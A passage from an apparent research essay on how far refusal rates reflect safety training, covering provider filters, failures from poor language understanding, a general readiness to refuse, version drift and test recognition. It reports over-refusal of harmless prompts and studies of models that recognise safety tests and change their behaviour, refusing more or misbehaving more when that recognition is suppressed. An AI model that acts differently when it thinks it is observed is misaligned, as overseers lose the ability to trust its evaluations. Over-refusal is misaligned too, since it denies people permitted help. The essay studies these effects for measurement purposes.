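If blocks count as refusals, the two systems are about equally safe on all three sets. If they don't, Opus 5 appears to refuse 17 to 35 percentage points less often than GPT-5 mini.

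Neither way of counting gives the refusal rate of the Opus 5 model alone. On JailbreakBench, the filter blocked 18 of the 97 prompts, and the model refused 69 of the other 79, or 87%. Without the filter, its refusal rate on all 97 could be anywhere from 71%, if it answered all 18 blocked prompts, to 90%, if it refused them all. The higher end seems more likely, since a filter probably catches many requests that the model would also refuse.

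Blocks were much less common for the other systems. GPT-5.6 sol had 146, the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none. Jordan breaks the blocks down by test set only for Opus 5, so readers cannot rank all six complete systems from these figures. GPT-5.6 sol, for example, wrote refusals to 71% of the HarmBench prompts, and its 146 blocks could include all of the remaining 55 prompts or none of them.

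The filter also accounts for most of Opus 5's apparent over-refusal. Of the 794 blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that their makers labelled harmless. On the 1,319 prompts of OR-Bench-Hard, which sound dangerous but are supposed to be innocent, the filter blocked 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model to be less cautious could therefore remove only about a quarter of these blocks and refusals. Haiku 4.5, which had no prompts blocked, refused 32.8% of the same set.

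The same problem affects other comparisons, such as *RefusalBench*'s results for Anthropic's models. Anzen Research, which audited Moonshot AI's open-weight model Kimi K3, warns that some of its own refusal figures measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

### Harmless replies that are not refusals

A weak model can appear safe because it does not understand what the user wants. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages. Each request came with the URL of a web page that would help with it. The model could decline to open the page, or open it and then decline to help.

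Four of the models were small open-weight ones, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. After opening the page, they gave harmful help in 64.3% of their English replies, but in only 52.7% on average for requests in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. Refusals stayed at about 25% of replies, while replies that failed to do the task in any usable way rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the lower rate of harmful help does not show an improvement in safety.

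To check comprehension, the researchers separately asked the models to summarise each harmful goal in English. The small models identified 99.2% of the goals from the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% from requests in the four other languages. When requests for copyrighted text were excluded, the rate of harmful help did not fall on requests the small models understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages), but it fell on those they did not understand, from 63.8% in English to 53.7% in the other languages.

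Nawal and colleagues also had a language model sort the replies judged harmless into genuine refusals and failures. The table gives the results for the small models and four proprietary ones. This second judge found some harmful content in the remaining few per cent of these replies.

| Language of request | Small models: refusals | Small models: failures | Proprietary: refusals | Proprietary: failures |
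|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.1% | 23.8% | 90.9% | 5.5% |
| Chinese | 60.8% | 37.5% | 81.6% | 12.9% |
| Swahili | 43.6% | 54.2% | 82.4% | 12.0% |
| Igbo | 27.3% | 71.1% | 65.6% | 27.8% |
| Lao | 23.3% | 71.2% | 88.2% | 8.2% |

No human checked these labels, and some vague replies could be deliberate attempts to withhold help. In a related test that required answers in Chinese or Hindi, failures made up 51.5% of the small models' harmless replies, or 34.5% if vague replies do not count as failures. Even at the lower figure, a large share of their harmless replies were not refusals.

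A model's poor understanding of a language can reverse a comparison between providers. A model's overall rate of harmful help is approximately how often it opened the page multiplied by how often it then gave harmful help. For requests in English, this rate is 26% for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In Swahili, it is 11% for Llama and 29% for Haiku. Haiku really was less safe in Swahili than in English, but Llama's lower rate in Swahili is probably due largely to its poor grasp of the language.

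Harmless requests help to separate these explanations. If a system also fails at harmless tasks in the same language, its low rate of harmful help is weak evidence of safety training. Comparing the two kinds of request can also reveal a real loss of safety. The four proprietary models opened pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. In Igbo, they were worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more likely to open pages.

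The instructions around a request also affect how often a model complies. When the researchers translated only the system prompt and the descriptions of the web tool, the same four models opened pages for harmful requests 5.8 to 12.1 points more often, depending on the language. The models' weights had not changed, so a gap of that size between two products can arise without any difference in training.

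### A general readiness to refuse

A high refusal rate on one topic may reflect how a model treats doubtful requests in general. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, on requests about power. The user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, to make someone else lose power, or to take someone else's power for themselves. A control group of requests shifted no power but might still be refused, such as requests for dark fiction or one-sided arguments on divisive issues.

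On average, models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power harmlessly, 14.5% of requests to reduce someone's power and 23.6% of requests to take it. They refused 20.3% of the control requests. Individual models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%.

The models ranked in much the same order by refusal rate for every kind of request. Rank correlations between any two kinds, including the control, ranged from 0.61 to 0.88. A model that often refused to help a user take someone's power also tended to refuse dark fiction. Martorell and colleagues conclude that the refusal rate seems to be a general feature of a model. In terms of signal detection theory, the models probably differ a good deal in their criterion, or how readily they refuse when in doubt.

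If a provider's model refuses more requests to help with power grabs than a competitor's, the tester should therefore check whether it also refuses more unrelated requests. If it does, the gap is only weak evidence that the provider took particular care over power in training. However, a correlation of 0.61 still allows for large differences between topics. For instance, the gap between Chinese and American developers' models was larger on requests about power than on the control requests, although the study did not establish a difference in either set of requests on its own.

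All 24 models also refused requests involving power grabs most often and those involving harmless gains least often. Models from different companies therefore differed more in how often they refused than in which of these requests they refused most.

The study does not show whether the general readiness to refuse comes from training or from a broad filter. The researchers gave every model the same short system prompt, which rules out the testers' instructions as a cause of the differences. They also turned reasoning off. In a preliminary test of eight models, reasoning lowered refusals on average, so the models' ranking could change in normal use. A higher refusal rate is also not necessarily better, because the power requests asked for no illegal or harmful methods and many people would want a model to answer most of them.

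Each model refused more often in some of the eight languages tested than in others, but there was little consistency between models in which languages these were. Averaged over all the models, refusal rates for the eight languages differed by at most 5 points for any kind of request, but a comparison in a single language can still favour one provider by accident.

### Why a few models cannot stand for a provider

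Refusal rates can differ more between two models from the same company than between two companies. The table shows the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts that each model in Jordan's screening refused, leaving out blocks by filters.

| Provider | Larger model | Smaller model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6.2% (Opus 5) | 32.8% (Haiku 4.5) | 19.5% |
| OpenAI | 9.9% (GPT-5.6 sol) | 25.9% (GPT-5 mini) | 17.9% |
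| Google | 19.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 7.0% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 13.2% |

The companies' averages differ by about 6 points, while the two models from each company differ by 12 to 27 points. Google's model was the most cautious of the larger models and the least cautious of the smaller ones, so a tester who picked only one size would have ranked Google first or last depending on the size. Sending more prompts would not solve this problem, just as it would not for the four Anthropic models in *RefusalBench*.

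Refusal rates can also differ greatly between successive versions of a provider's model. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help with safety research, although refusals had been frequent in its earlier rounds of testing. Compliance with requests for harmful persuasion also rose and fell across versions of Gemini Pro. If a provider's training methods produce such different results within a year, one version's rate is weak evidence of how those methods perform in general.

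Providers can change a model without changing its name. Of the nine model names Jordan used, only GPT-5 mini's referred to a fixed version, so anyone repeating the experiment might test different versions of the other eight. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) reports two runs in which language models screened biological sequences. The providers changed the deployed versions between the runs, and some of the models' verdicts also changed.

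When one company trains a model to imitate another company's, the new model's refusal rate may partly reflect the other company's safety training. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied two small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate about 800,000 examples written by its large model R1. DeepSeek documented safety training for R1, using 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe, but none for the small models. The small models still refused some harmful requests. When one of them sometimes refused a request and sometimes answered it, the first sentence of its reasoning often determined which it did. The same sentences had broadly the same effect on the other model. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models inherited this pattern from R1.

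### When a model recognises a test

Many test prompts look artificial, which may affect how a model responds. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes simple classifiers that use the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to distinguish test prompts from real ones. The classifiers correctly identified current safety tests as tests. When models reason in writing, their reasoning sometimes includes an explicit statement that they may be taking a test.

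Refusal rates can be much higher when this happens. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* sorted replies from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 55 harmful prompts, 500 per prompt, by what the model had written in its reasoning.

| Statement in the reasoning | Replies that refused |
|---|---|
| No mention of a test | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety | 79.8% |

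These figures do not prove that recognising a safety test causes refusals, because a blatantly harmful prompt may cause both the recognition and the refusal. Giving every prompt equal weight narrows the gap between the first and last rows from 45 points to 35. In the experiment behind the 21.9-point gap mentioned earlier, the researchers themselves inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning. Refusals were more common when the sentence said that the user was testing the model's ability to refuse than when it said that the user was testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions. The test's purpose, as stated in the reasoning, evidently affects refusals, although this experiment did not compare a test with ordinary use.

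*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. A test could therefore understate a model's safety as well as overstate it.

Other researchers have tried to suppress models' recognition that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a 2025 talk, describes tests in which Anthropic weakened internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more often. Bharadwaj, summarising research by UK AISI and the company Goodfire, reports that newer open-weight models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

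It is hard to weaken a model's recognition that it is being tested without also weakening its refusals. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, altered the neurons in the open-weight model QwQ-32B whose activity differed most between reasoning that mentioned a test and reasoning that did not. The mentions nearly disappeared, and the model refused less often. The refusal rate fell from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model had not originally mentioned a test. Altering the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

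Feng and colleagues estimate that the missing mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the fall in refusals. About half came from a direct effect of the altered parts on refusal. The remaining 39% to 47% could have come from recognition the model did not put into words, or from other internal changes. Experiments that suppress recognition may therefore exaggerate how much recognition raises refusal rates in tests.

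There is also evidence of a small effect. A LessWrong post on verbalised evaluation awareness reports that adding or removing mentions of a test in the reasoning of eight open-weight models changed their answers little. But a model may respond to a test without mentioning it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by the internal activity of all six models they studied, although at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign that it recognised a test. The internal measure hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test.

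In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style during tests. After they removed every detected mention of a test from the models' reasoning, a 7-point difference in style remained in one model and a 65-point difference in a smaller one. Searching a model's reasoning for such mentions is therefore not enough to detect every change in its behavior during tests. An Effective Altruism Forum post on eval-related prompt cues, based on 32,000 replies from six models, likewise reports that the framing of the prompt predicted changes in refusal better than anything the models wrote about being tested.

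Test recognition distorts a comparison most when one provider's models recognise tests more often than another's. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports how often models recognised that a scenario was fictional and changed their behaviour: 60% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The scenarios tested whether the models themselves would misbehave, not whether they would refuse harmful requests, so these rates may not apply to refusal tests.

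A rough calculation shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose two systems both refuse 80% of harmful requests that they take for safety tests and 35% of the rest, roughly the rates for Qwen3-32B. If one recognises 60% of the tests and the other recognises 17%, their measured refusal rates will be 62% and 43%. In ordinary use, both will refuse 35% if they take no requests for tests. This assumes that recognising a test causes the whole difference in refusals, so the real distortion is probably smaller.

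### What the rates are still good for

Most people who use these comparisons don't need to know why one system refuses more often. A school choosing a chat assistant gets the filter, system prompt and model together, and a harmful answer does the same damage whichever part failed. The 90% rate for Opus 5 on JailbreakBench is the right figure for the school, and 71% would be misleading. The cause matters more to someone who plans to change one of the parts, such as a firm building its own product on the model with a different system prompt.

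If one system gives harmful help on 5% of a shared list of prompts and another on 50%, a tester has good reason to prefer the first for requests of that kind. Attributing the gap to safety training is riskier, since blocks alone accounted for 35 points of Opus 5's refusal rate on HarmBench. The case for training is stronger when the tester runs two open-weight models on the same machines, with the same system prompt and no filters. The main alternative explanations are then policy, inability, familiarity and recognition.

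Repeating a test can show whether a system has changed, even if the absolute rate is hard to interpret. If the prompts, judge, interface and settings stay the same, a biased judge or an odd choice of prompts will often affect both results similarly. A sudden rise in refusals to help with safety research, for instance, would be worth investigating whatever its cause. Repetition works less well if the new version was trained on the prompts or is better at recognising tests, so testers need to add some new prompts each time.

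### Designs that isolate training

The simplest way to separate a filter's effect from the model's is to run the same weights with and without the filter. A provider can do this internally. Outsiders can do it for open-weight models by comparing the provider's service with a copy they run themselves, using the same system prompt and settings. For closed models, outsiders can at least record blocks separately, as Jordan did, and report the range of rates the model alone could have.

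Researchers can see what training changed by comparing versions of a model that differ in only one part of their training, as OpenAI did to test safe completions. Outsiders can compare versions of OLMo 3, a family of open models, because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes a copy after each stage of training. The models first learn to continue text, then to imitate good replies, then to prefer better replies to worse ones. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check.

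Whether a model recognizes a test can also change during training. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model had recognized a test in its outputs after each training stage.

| Stage | Outputs with some sign of recognition |
|---|---|
| Continuing text | 0.9% |
| Imitating good replies | 3.4% |
| Preferring better replies | 3.8% |
| Rewards for checkable answers | 6.1% |

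Feng and colleagues found a similar pattern on two sets of harmful prompts. Mentions of a test were about equally common after the two middle stages and much more common after the last. If refusals also rose in the last stage, researchers could not assume that the model had become safer, because it might only have recognised the test more often. They would need to measure both refusals and mentions of a test at each stage, and to send the same requests in a form that looks like ordinary use, much as Burnat and Davidson did in their pilot with a smaller OLMo model.

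Reworded and held-out prompts test whether a system's refusal rate depends on familiarity with the public prompts. Suppose system A refuses 97% of a public list and 85% of a new private list on the same topics, while system B refuses 92% and 90%. A leads by 5 points on the public list but trails by 5 on the private one. B's drop of only 2 points suggests that the new prompts are not much harder in general, so A has probably learned something specific to the public list, unless the new wording exploits some other weakness in A.

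Matched harmless requests show whether training taught a model to recognise harm better or just to refuse more. If a stage of training raises refusals of harmful requests from 70% to 85% and of harmless ones from 5% to 15%, d' goes from about 2.2 to 2.1. The model refuses more readily but is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. In their experiment with blank images, Zhang and colleagues also measured the change in the harmful and harmless sets separately. Researchers could compare two stages of training the same way, without relying on the bell curves behind d'.

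A comparison between two providers should use harmful requests that both providers' policies forbid and harmless requests that both allow. Otherwise, a model may lose points for doing what its provider trained it to do.
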